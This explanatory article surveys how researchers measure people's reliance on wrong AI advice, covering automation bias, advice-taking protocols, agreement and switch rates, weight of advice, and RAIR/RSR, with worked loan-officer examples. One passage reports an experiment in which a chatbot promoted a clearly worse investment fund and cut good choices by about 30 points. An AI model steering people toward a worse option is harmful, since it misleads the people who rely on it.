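# Measuring whether people follow erroneous AI advice

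## How advice-taking experiments work

People increasingly make decisions with advice from AI systems. This advice can be any answer, recommendation or claim, such as a predicted risk of default shown to a loan officer or a list of suspected findings shown to a radiologist. The person makes the final decision, and the advice is sometimes wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists and later computer scientists have run experiments to measure how often people follow wrong advice. Most of these researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

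In a hypothetical trial, a participant reads a short profile of a loan applicant and predicts whether the applicant will repay. Her initial decision is "yes", and she rates her confidence at five on a seven-point scale. The screen then shows an AI system's prediction, "no", with a brief explanation that mentions the applicant's past debts. She ticks the features mentioned in the explanation, which lets the researchers check that she has read it. She then answers the original question again and gives a new confidence rating. Her final decision is "no". The lender's records show that the applicant did repay, so the reference answer, which the researchers treat as correct, is "yes". Her initial decision was therefore correct, while the AI's advice and her final decision were both wrong.

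The loan example is invented, but the sequence follows *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment where participants made binary predictions about people from their profiles, with advice from one AI system or several. The initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists all eight and shows that three schools of measurement label them differently. Much of the disagreement over how often people follow bad advice arises because researchers count different outcomes and divide by different totals.

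### Judges, advisors and autopilots

Psychologists study advice-taking with a judge-advisor system, in which an advisor gives an opinion and a judge makes the final decision. Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley studied this arrangement in 1995. Researchers compare the judge's opinion before the advice with the decision after it to measure how much weight the judge gave the advice. Judges tend to give their own first opinion more weight than it deserves. They often discount advice more heavily the farther it is from that opinion, though *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advisors, also cites clinicians who moved toward an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it at first.

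Advice-taking experiments also grew out of human-factors research, the study of people operating machines. Its central concept is automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots in airline-style cockpits, describe this bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contradictory information. An omission error happens when the automation fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too.

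Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, counted both how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates worked through simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and the map never did. Skitka planted twelve failures in the aid, as researchers often do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, of which students followed an average of 3.92. Over the whole session, students with the aid still made more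 correct responses (88.67 against 83.68) because the aid was right most of the time.

The omission errors persisted in a follow-up experiment with 48 participants working alone and 48 pairs. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, and neither working in pairs, special training, nor an on-screen reminder to verify reduced that number.

Skitka could measure omission errors against a baseline because the students without an aid faced the same events. Commission errors had no such baseline, because those students received no instructions to follow. The judge-advisor design provides one by comparing each participant's answers before and after the advice. But most of these experiments don't capture omission errors, because the AI answers every question and participants can't mistake its silence for a sign that nothing is wrong. Omission errors can occur with tools that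 mark only what looks suspicious, as many medical systems do.

### Answering before the advice, or with it

In a sequential protocol, the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. In a concurrent protocol, the question and the advice appear together and the participant answers once. Researchers also call these two-step and one-step workflows, or human-first and AI-first workflows.

Because the sequential protocol records a first answer, researchers can pick out the trials in which the participant initially disagreed with the AI and measure how often the participant switched to its answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 such trials from 27 participants. Participants switched 81.8% of the time when they had given their initial confidence the lowest of five ratings, and 35.9% of the time when they had given it the highest. The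 sample is small, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. A first answer also lets researchers calculate how well somebody could have done by combining the person's information with the AI's in the best possible way, and judge the actual decisions against that, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains.

A concurrent experiment records only the final decision, which may match the advice by coincidence. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) ran both protocols side by side and shows how much of the agreement can be coincidental. In the experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI tool put a red triangle beside the findings it rated as likely. Eleven of the radiologists saw the triangles from the start. The other eight saw them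 only after entering a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the concurrent group and 89% in the sequential group. But the sequential group changed only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, so about 88 of those 89 percentage points were in place before any advice arrived. This early agreement was high because most dogs do not have most of the 33 conditions, and the radiologists and the AI independently judged most of them absent. Earlier agreement can't be separated from the AI's influence in the concurrent group, which saw the AI's diagnoses from the start.

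One way around the problem is to include a comparison group that receives no advice, as Skitka's experiment did. This measures the average effect of advice but doesn't identify the particular cases in which advice changed the outcome. Fogliato and colleagues used a feature of their interface instead. It marked a finding with a triangle only when the AI's confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold had similar confidence scores and differed mainly in whether they were marked. Radiologists in the concurrent group identified 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, compared with 40% and 25% in the sequential group. The triangle influenced both groups, but it had a larger effect on the concurrent group, who saw it from the start.

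That last comparison also shows that asking for a first answer can change the behaviour researchers want to observe, which is the main drawback of the sequential protocol. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists in the concurrent group accepted it 71% of the time and those in the sequential group 65%. The sequential group was also less willing to take good advice. On the findings where experts disagree least, it was slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%). With 19 participants, these gaps are suggestive at best. More strikingly, the sequential group revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which it and the AI had initially differed. Fogliato and colleagues point to earlier psychological work on why people resist reversing a decision, including sunk costs and the discomfort of admitting a mistake.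 Reopening a finished analysis also takes effort.

Other evidence on the effect of answering first is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) says that answering first reduces overreliance but may lead experts to ignore an AI more accurate than they are. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reviews several comparisons of answering before and after seeing the AI's advice, and concludes that the effect on decisions is not entirely clear. According to OwnYourAI's second-hand summary of *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people took part online in a fictional student-support task, and answering first increased overreliance, contrary to expectation. If that result holds up, answering first cannot be relied on to keep people from following bad advice.

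Order also matters in longer tasks. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who could use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, from the start with people who first worked alone. Early access helped when time was short but could do harm when there was time to think. This finding concerns the quality of people's reasoning rather than their willingness to adopt an answer, but it suggests that the order of steps in an experiment can affect the results.

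Sequential experiments record the influence of advice much better than concurrent ones, but they require participants to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A concurrent experiment more closely resembles opening a tool and finding its answer already on the screen.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Many researchers ask people how much they trust an AI system, which is much easier than testing whether they follow its advice. The answers are useful, but they measure an attitude rather than reliance, which is behaviour in which the advice affects the decision. A person may rely on a system she distrusts because she has no alternative, or may trust a system because it keeps agreeing with her, without its advice affecting her decisions.

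Experiments on wrong advice need to record each participant's decision on each piece of advice, because even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show which advice they followed. Suppose an AI gives ten pieces of advice, two of them wrong, and two participants each follow eight. The first rejects only the two wrong pieces, while the second accepts both of those and rejects two correct ones. Their overall rates of following the AI are identical, and their trust ratings may be too, even though the second participant followed all the wrong advice.

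People's stated trust in a system is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and believing the system followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425, but the score accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following. OwnYourAI also reports only a weak correlation between stated trust and behaviour in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues.

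Sometimes people rate advisors differently but act on their advice to the same extent. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisors, but donations did not differ across the three conditions. Since neither kind of advisor shifted donations, the experiment doesn't show whether people would follow bad advice further from a chatbot or from a person. However, anyone who had collected only the ratings would have wrongly predicted a difference in donations. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes a similar result among radiologists, who thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from AI but relied on it just as much.

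Skitka's students, by contrast, underrated the aid. They estimated that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed roughly two thirds of its wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy did make more errors of both kinds. But a researcher who had asked only how reliable the aid seemed would have concluded that the students were wary of it.

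Questionnaires about behaviour have the same difficulty. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) developed a scale for people's tendency to monitor automation too little, and tested it on 475 online respondents. Scores on the items about monitoring correlated at −0.42 with complacency in imagined scenarios, where respondents stated how often they would check the machine. Both measures were therefore self-reported. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that a record of actual monitoring, such as eye-tracking data, would be stronger evidence.

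### The field in 2026

The April 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis gives the best picture of who takes part in these experiments and under which protocol. They searched Scopus in mid-2025 and the ACM Digital Library, a computing archive, that December for work from 2018 onwards, following PRISMA, a standard procedure for documenting how reviewers select studies. Of the 729 results, 22 studies qualified, most of them from 2023 to 2025. To qualify, a study had to be a full, peer-reviewed paper reporting a quantitative experiment with human participants. It also had to use participants' behaviour to measure appropriate reliance, meaning whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching.

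Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis included, 20 used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, with two using both. Their selection criteria probably favoured sequential experiments, because several of the qualifying measures require an initial decision. The 22 do not include the radiology experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which had a concurrent group and expert participants. Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that their criteria may also miss work that studies the same behaviour under the name "appropriate trust".

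Twenty of the studies also relied on novices, mostly crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. The studies averaged 309 participants, though sizes varied widely. The tasks included identifying birds, solving mazes, judging hotel reviews and approving loans, and in 45% of the studies they were unrelated to what the participants knew about. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of running a real one. Nearly all the studies asked participants to choose from a fixed set of options, and the reviewers found little work on generated text, where there is often no single correct answer.

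The typical result in this literature therefore describes laypeople who answer an unfamiliar question, with little at stake, and then see advice about it. It is unclear how far these results apply to professionals. The veterinary radiologists stood by 95% of their disputed diagnoses, which is a reason to doubt that the results apply unchanged.

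## What counts as following advice

Researchers mainly measure following by the agreement rate or the switch rate when a question has a fixed set of answers, and by weight of advice when the answer is a number. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) give the formulas for all three, alongside many related measures, in *Under what influence*. They argue that agreement and switching alone cannot show how an AI system affects people's decisions.

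### Agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

Suppose a loan officer decides on 20 applications with advice from an AI system, and 16 of her final decisions match the advice. Her agreement rate is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. Researchers don't need her initial decisions to calculate this rate, so they can use it in concurrent experiments.

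The measure is weak because two parties who are usually right will usually agree, even if neither influences the other. Suppose the officer is right on 80% of applications when she works alone, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then right on 72% of applications (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 2% (0.2 × 0.1). With only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so they match on 74% of applications before she has seen any advice. An agreement rate of 80% is only six percentage points higher.

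Coincidental agreement is similarly common in real data. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. On average, people and the AI initially disagreed in about 33% of cases, so roughly two thirds of the decisions matched without any influence. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians, Campagner and colleagues found agreement rates as high as 81%, while the highest score on their index of AI influence was 0.27. These figures measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but a reader who saw only the agreement rate would probably have expected a higher influence score.

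### Switch rate

The switch rate leaves out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start:

switch rate = changes from disagreement to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements

Suppose the same officer had recorded her initial decisions, and 14 of the 20 already matched the advice. She then switched to the advice on two of the other six, bringing the total to 16 matches. Her agreement rate is 80% (16 of 20), but her switch rate is 33% (2 of 6).

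Leaving out cases where the officer's initial answer matched the AI's removes most coincidental agreement, but it also shrinks the sample. An officer who initially disagreed with the AI only once has a switch rate of either 0% or 100%. The AI may also have influenced officers in the excluded cases. An officer who leans toward "yes" and then sees the AI's "yes" may stop looking for problems that would have changed her mind.

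The switch rate can also miss the influence of advice when a question has more than two possible answers. A doctor may abandon her first diagnosis because of the AI's advice but settle on one that neither she nor the AI had proposed. She is then counted as not having followed the advice.

Advice can also affect people who reject it. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment on how 440 people judged their own answers when a computer's recommendation contradicted them. Participants were less confident when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. These people count as unaffected under the switch rate. Campagner and colleagues define influence more broadly, to include a rise or fall in confidence.

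### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way toward the advice. Weight of advice expresses the size of this move as a fraction of the original gap:

weight of advice = |final decision − initial decision| ÷ |advice − initial decision|

If the officer first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 40%, the AI says 80%, and she settles on 50%, she has moved 10 points across a gap of 40. Her weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means that she adopted it in full. Other sequences of answers are harder to interpret:

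| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Weight of advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 50 | 0.25 | She moved a quarter of the way |
| 40 | 80 | 30 | 0.25 | She moved away from the advice |
| 40 | 80 | 90 | 1.25 | She moved past the advice |
| 78 | 80 | 79 | 0.5 | She moved one point across a tiny gap |
| 80 | 80 | 85 | Undefined | She started at the advice |

The second row gives the same result as the first because the formula uses absolute distances, which ignore direction. Researchers can fix this by keeping the signs, so that the second row becomes −0.25. The third row is harder to fix. Capping the value at 1 treats the officer as having adopted the advice exactly, but discarding it removes someone whom the advice may have affected strongly. The last row usually has to be dropped because the formula would require dividing by zero.

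Campagner and colleagues also list a version that measures the distance left between the final decision and the advice. In the first row, this version gives 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, and the two versions add up to 1. In the third row, it gives 0.25, the same value it would give if the officer had stopped at 70.

Averages can mislead too. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. If the advice is wrong, only the second group contains people who made the AI's full error.

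All three formulas assume that the advice is a single answer. They don't cover a system that declines to answer, or a reader who accepts one claim in a long text and rejects another.

### Why a match does not prove influence

To say that someone followed advice is to claim that the advice affected her decision. Researchers can't observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the advice, so they use either her initial decision or the decisions of a control group as a substitute for what she would have decided without it.

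An initial decision is a good substitute only if the person would otherwise have stuck to it. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 lesions from video clips, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI system's advice. A doctor whose second diagnosis moved to the AI's may have followed the advice, or may have judged the clip differently on another day. A change unrelated to the advice is less likely when the second answer comes a minute after the first, but people still change their minds on a second look. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking another group to answer twice without advice.

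A control group avoids this problem. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people online to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that this share fell from 64% to 34%, in an experiment with 3,700 participants.

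These figures give three measures of following. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 66% of people chose it, which is the agreement rate. Without the chatbot's encouragement, 36% chose it, so the chatbot raised the share by 30 percentage points. The chatbot could have misled only the 64% who would otherwise have chosen well, so by the third measure it misled 30 ÷ 64, or 47%, of them.

### Inferring acceptance from a control group

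Berger and colleagues used the same division for four of their ten datasets, in which separate groups of people had worked with and without advice. They calculated it for each case, such as a single news headline or hotel review. The potential for change was the share of the group without advice that disagreed with the AI, and the actual change was the difference between that share and the advised group's. If 40% of the group without advice and 25% of the advised group disagreed with the AI about a headline, the actual change was 15 points out of a possible 40, an acceptance rate of 37.5%. They then averaged these rates separately for right and wrong advice.

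Some cases don't give a usable ratio. If everybody in the control group already agreed with the AI, the potential for change is zero. If the advised group disagreed with the AI more than the control group did, the ratio is negative. Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate to zero in both situations, and also when the ratio was above 1. Setting it to zero when there was no potential for change lowers the average, because it records a rejection where nobody had anything to accept. Setting negative ratios to zero raises the average, because chance differences between the groups then count only when they look like acceptance.

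This upward bias can be large when few people judge each case. In the hotel-review dataset, only five control participants judged each review. Suppose the advice on one review has no effect, but by chance three of five control participants disagree with the AI, compared with one of five advised participants. The ratio is (60 − 20) ÷ 60, or 67%. If the two groups' results are swapped, the ratio is negative and is set to zero. The average of the two results is 33%, even though the advice had no effect.

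A comparison with a control group also shows only the net change. The 30-point change in the fund experiment might mean that the chatbot led 30% of people to choose the worse fund, or that it led 35% to choose it and made another 5% wary enough to avoid it.

For the other datasets, Berger and colleagues had answers from the same people with and without advice, so they could count acceptance directly. Across all ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases and adopted the AI's in about 20%. Researchers who count good and bad reliance separately call shares of this kind RAIR and RSR. The estimate for wrong advice is somewhat uncertain because four of the datasets depend on control groups.

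### Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found almost the reverse, and its result was widely reported. People who consulted an AI assistant followed its wrong answers about four times in five. The three experiments used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer and a correct answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

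Each participant typed answers to seven puzzles. Participants could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a chat window, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden prompts made the assistant give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 had no assistant and 238 could open the chat.

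| Study 1 | Opened the chat | Followed the advice, if they opened it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 45.8% |
| Assistant right | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Assistant wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

Participants with access to the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

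In the second experiment, 485 people could use the assistant on every puzzle except one, which came at a random point and served as the baseline. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy on the baseline puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice once they had opened the chat (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). The third experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback. Pooled with a small extra online sample, the three experiments cover 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials.

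Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. How much people scrutinized the output is harder to establish than whether they followed it. The 79.8% would include both a participant who copied the answer at a glance and one who read the assistant's explanation closely, tried to check it and still found it convincing.

### Testing the 79.8% figure

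The 79.8% rate of following wrong answers covers only trials in which the participant opened the chat. Participants opened it on 52.8% of faulty trials and never saw the wrong answer on the rest. They therefore consulted the assistant and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all faulty trials (0.528 × 0.798).

The participants who saw the wrong answer had chosen to open the chat. Those who were stuck on a puzzle had more reason to open it than those who had already spotted the trick. Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more opened the chat more often, and that those who enjoy effortful thinking opened it less often. The rate of following would probably have been lower than 79.8% if the wrong answer had appeared on everyone's screen.

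Some of the matches must also be coincidences, because the assistant gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of by themselves. Without the assistant, participants got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and the puzzles are designed so that many of those errors will be the intuitive one. If a participant was about to write "ten cents", asked the assistant and got the same answer, they count as having followed its advice. Since nobody recorded participants' initial answers, these participants look the same as those who changed their minds.

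The accuracy figures don't have these problems, because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned people to work with or without the assistant. Accuracy was 45.8% without the assistant and 31.5% when the assistant was wrong. The difference of 14.3 points is the net loss of correct answers among everyone who had access to a faulty assistant, including those who never opened the chat. It amounts to 31% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct (14.3 ÷ 45.8).

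If an unopened chat window has no effect, the whole 14.3-point loss in accuracy falls on the 52.8% of trials in which people opened it, so the loss in those trials was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). The second experiment gives this assumption some support, because participants who opened the chat once or never were about as accurate as people doing the puzzle without an assistant.

The fall in accuracy understates the assistant's influence. A participant who would have made a different mistake but adopts the assistant's instead is wrong either way, so accuracy doesn't change. A wrong answer may also prompt someone to think harder and reach the right one, which offsets some of the accuracy lost on other trials. Sampling error aside, the wrong answer therefore changed what people wrote on at least 14% of faulty trials, and people adopted it, for whatever reason, on about 42%. The share of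 trials on which they adopted it because the assistant gave it probably lies between those figures.

The same reasoning may explain much of the gap between 79.8% and the 20% that Berger and colleagues found. Their figure leaves out people who agreed with the wrong advice from the start, and much of it comes from people who had already given a different answer. The tasks and participants also differed, so the two rates can't be treated as estimates of the same quantity.

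### Incentives and feedback

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered 238 of the 450 participants $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants also learned after each puzzle whether their answer had been right. The other 212 received neither payment nor feedback.

| Study 3 | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, if they opened the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |
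| Correct without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss of accuracy, in points | 11.7 | 18.7 |

The rate of following wrong advice fell by more than 22 points, while the rate of following right advice rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. Participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Shaw and Nave combined the payment with the feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

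The accuracy figures show no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from a faulty assistant. Motivated participants did much better when the assistant was wrong, but they also did much better without it, and the gap between the two did not shrink. With a wrong assistant, the unmotivated group lost 28% of the answers they would have got right without it, and the motivated group lost 29%. The loss appeared to grow from 11.7 to 18.7 points, but this could be chance, because each participant answered only one puzzle without the assistant and the baselines are therefore uncertain by several points. Part of the fall in following may have come from people who worked out the answer themselves and so did not need the assistant's.

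### Preferring one adviser and following another

Shaw and Nave's participants chose whether to ask, so their attitudes to AI could affect both who saw the advice and who followed it. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, separated these two effects in a series of investment experiments published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. The Ukrainian news site Ракурс describes the design in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"). More than 1,250 participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a person or an AI system. They then made an initial investment decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser, and could revise their decision, with real money at stake.

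Most participants preferred a human adviser, but they moved about equally far toward the advice whichever adviser they got. Random assignment makes this comparison stronger than a before-and-after measure because participants who would have revised their investments without any advice should be equally common in both groups. Their revisions therefore can't explain a difference between the advisers or easily hide one.

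In a poster from the same university, Musso and Kappes (2023) outlined two experiments that are probably part of the same project. Participants said which adviser they preferred, then played an investment game for money with advice from one of the two. The first experiment had 138 people and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 people and 26 rounds.

The City St George's researchers compare their result to learning styles, where somebody may prefer to watch a video but learn more from a text. On this view, disliking AI affects whom people choose to ask but not how much they use the advice once they have it. Dislike could still protect people from wrong advice when they are free not to ask, as Shaw and Nave's participants were. But the researchers note that people in Britain and the United States increasingly ask AI for advice even as their attitudes to it worsen, so this protection may be limited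 in practice. The contrast is sharpest among young people, who dislike AI more than older people do but also use it more.

Other investment experiments do find a difference between advisers, though not always in the same direction. In a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts found that 384 people gave more weight to investment advice labelled as human, but only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, both the chatbot and human advisers with a financial incentive steered people toward the fund they promoted, but the chatbot did so more effectively. The form of the advice may partly explain why the results differ, because Roberts varied the stated source of a recommendation, whereas the chatbot could argue for its fund in conversation.

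## Counting reliance when the right answer is known

The agreement rate, the switch rate and weight of advice do not account for whether the advice is right. A loan officer who switches to the AI's answer on ten applications gets the same switch rate whether she corrected ten mistakes or made ten new ones. Researchers who know the right answer to every question can count good and bad reliance separately. They do so in three main ways, which can give very different figures for the same decisions.

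### Eight outcomes, three sets of labels

Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications, and the lender knows which applicants repaid. Before seeing an AI's advice, she gets 60 right. The AI gets 80 right, and its errors are unrelated to hers. Both are therefore right on 48 applications (60% of 80), and only the AI is right on 32. On the 20 applications the AI gets wrong, the officer is right on 12 and gives the same wrong answer as the AI on eight.

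She then sees the advice and keeps every answer that matches it. She switches to the AI's wrong answer on six of the 12 applications where only she was right, and to its right answer on 24 of the 32 where only the AI was right. The table sorts her decisions into the eight possible outcomes and shows how each school of measurement labels each outcome.

| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional count | RAIR and RSR | Technology dominance |
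|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 48 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
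| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional count applies the usual definitions of overreliance and under-reliance to the final decision, whatever the officer thought beforehand.

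Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed using the person's initial decision as well. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when they start wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people keep their answer when they start right and the AI is wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agree.

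The technology-dominance school began with *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023). It names all eight outcomes and calls them beneficial or detrimental according to whether the final decision is right. In this scheme, an officer who replaces her wrong answer with the AI's right one shows "beneficial overreliance", although the other two schools think she should do this.

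Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional count, ten used RAIR and RSR, and two used the dominance measures. All three methods measure reliance by how the answer turned out, not by whether following the advice was reasonable at the time. They also count advice as right even if its explanation is wrong.

The officer's 100 decisions give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
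|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | (48 + 24 + 6) ÷ 100 | 78% |
| Agreement rate | (48 + 24 + 6 + 8) ÷ 100 | 86% |
| Switch rate | (24 + 6) ÷ 44 | 68% |
| Overreliance, by final answers | (6 + 8) ÷ 20 | 70% |
| Under-reliance, by final answers | 8 ÷ 80 | 10% |
| RSR | 6 ÷ 12 | 50% |
| RAIR | 24 ÷ 32 | 75% |

### Why 70% and 50% describe the same behaviour

By the traditional count, the officer accepted 70% of the wrong advice. By RSR, she resisted it half the time. The gap comes from the eight applications that she and the AI both got wrong from the start. The traditional count includes them as overreliance and RSR leaves them out. The two figures are linked:

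overreliance = share of wrong advice she already agreed with + share she disagreed with × (1 − RSR)

For the officer, this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%.

The traditional overreliance rate therefore depends on the officer's skill as well as on how she responds to advice. A better officer, who gets 90% right alone but also gives in to half of the wrong advice that contradicts her, would have a rate of 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). An officer who gets 60% right and never reads the advice would have an RSR of 100% but an overreliance rate of 40%, because she makes the same mistake as the AI on eight of the 20 applications.

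The same problem makes under-reliance look lower than it is. The officer rejected right advice on only 8 of 80 applications (10%), but she had already reached the right answer on 48 of them. On the other 32, the advice contradicted her, and she rejected it 8 times (25%).

Both figures are correct. A lender who wants to know how many of the AI's errors get past the officer needs the 70%, while a psychologist studying how often the AI's advice leads her to give up a right answer needs the 50%. Confusingly, researchers use the word "overreliance" for both. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use it only for cases where the person gave up a right answer, so by their definition the officer overrelied six times, not 14.

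### Reading RAIR and RSR together

RAIR and RSR need to be interpreted together. Somebody who accepts all advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and somebody who ignores all advice has the opposite. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) point out that a treatment that raises RAIR while lowering RSR has merely made people rely on the AI more.

A high RSR can reflect stubbornness rather than good judgement. In their 2023 experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. After answering, participants saw an AI's verdict on the review and could revise their answer. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI most.

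| | RAIR: switched to right advice | RSR: kept right answer | 1 − RSR: switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.6% |

The last column suggests that, without the highlighted words, participants could hardly tell right advice from wrong, since they switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice. They kept their right answers because they kept most of their answers, whether right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues, however, take the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. The highlighting raised RAIR by nine points without a significant change in RSR. This is better evidence that participants could tell right advice from wrong, though the gap between the two switching rates was still only about eight points.

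The loan officer's gap is 25 points (75% against 50%), but even this doesn't prove that she can spot the AI's errors. When she and the AI disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so she may only be noticing when her own answer is unreliable.

The 2022 and 2023 papers also set different standards for calling reliance appropriate. The earlier one requires both RAIR and RSR to be better than chance, which for a yes-or-no question means above 50%. The officer just misses this, with an RSR of exactly 50%. The later paper requires the person with advice to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. At 78%, the officer beats her own 60% but not the AI's 80%. Her number of right final answers is:

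48 + 12 × RSR + 32 × RAIR

With her RAIR of 75%, the officer would have to keep her right answer on nine of the 12 applications, rather than six, to beat the AI. The formula also shows that RAIR matters more when the AI is more accurate, because a larger share of the disagreements are then the officer's mistakes.

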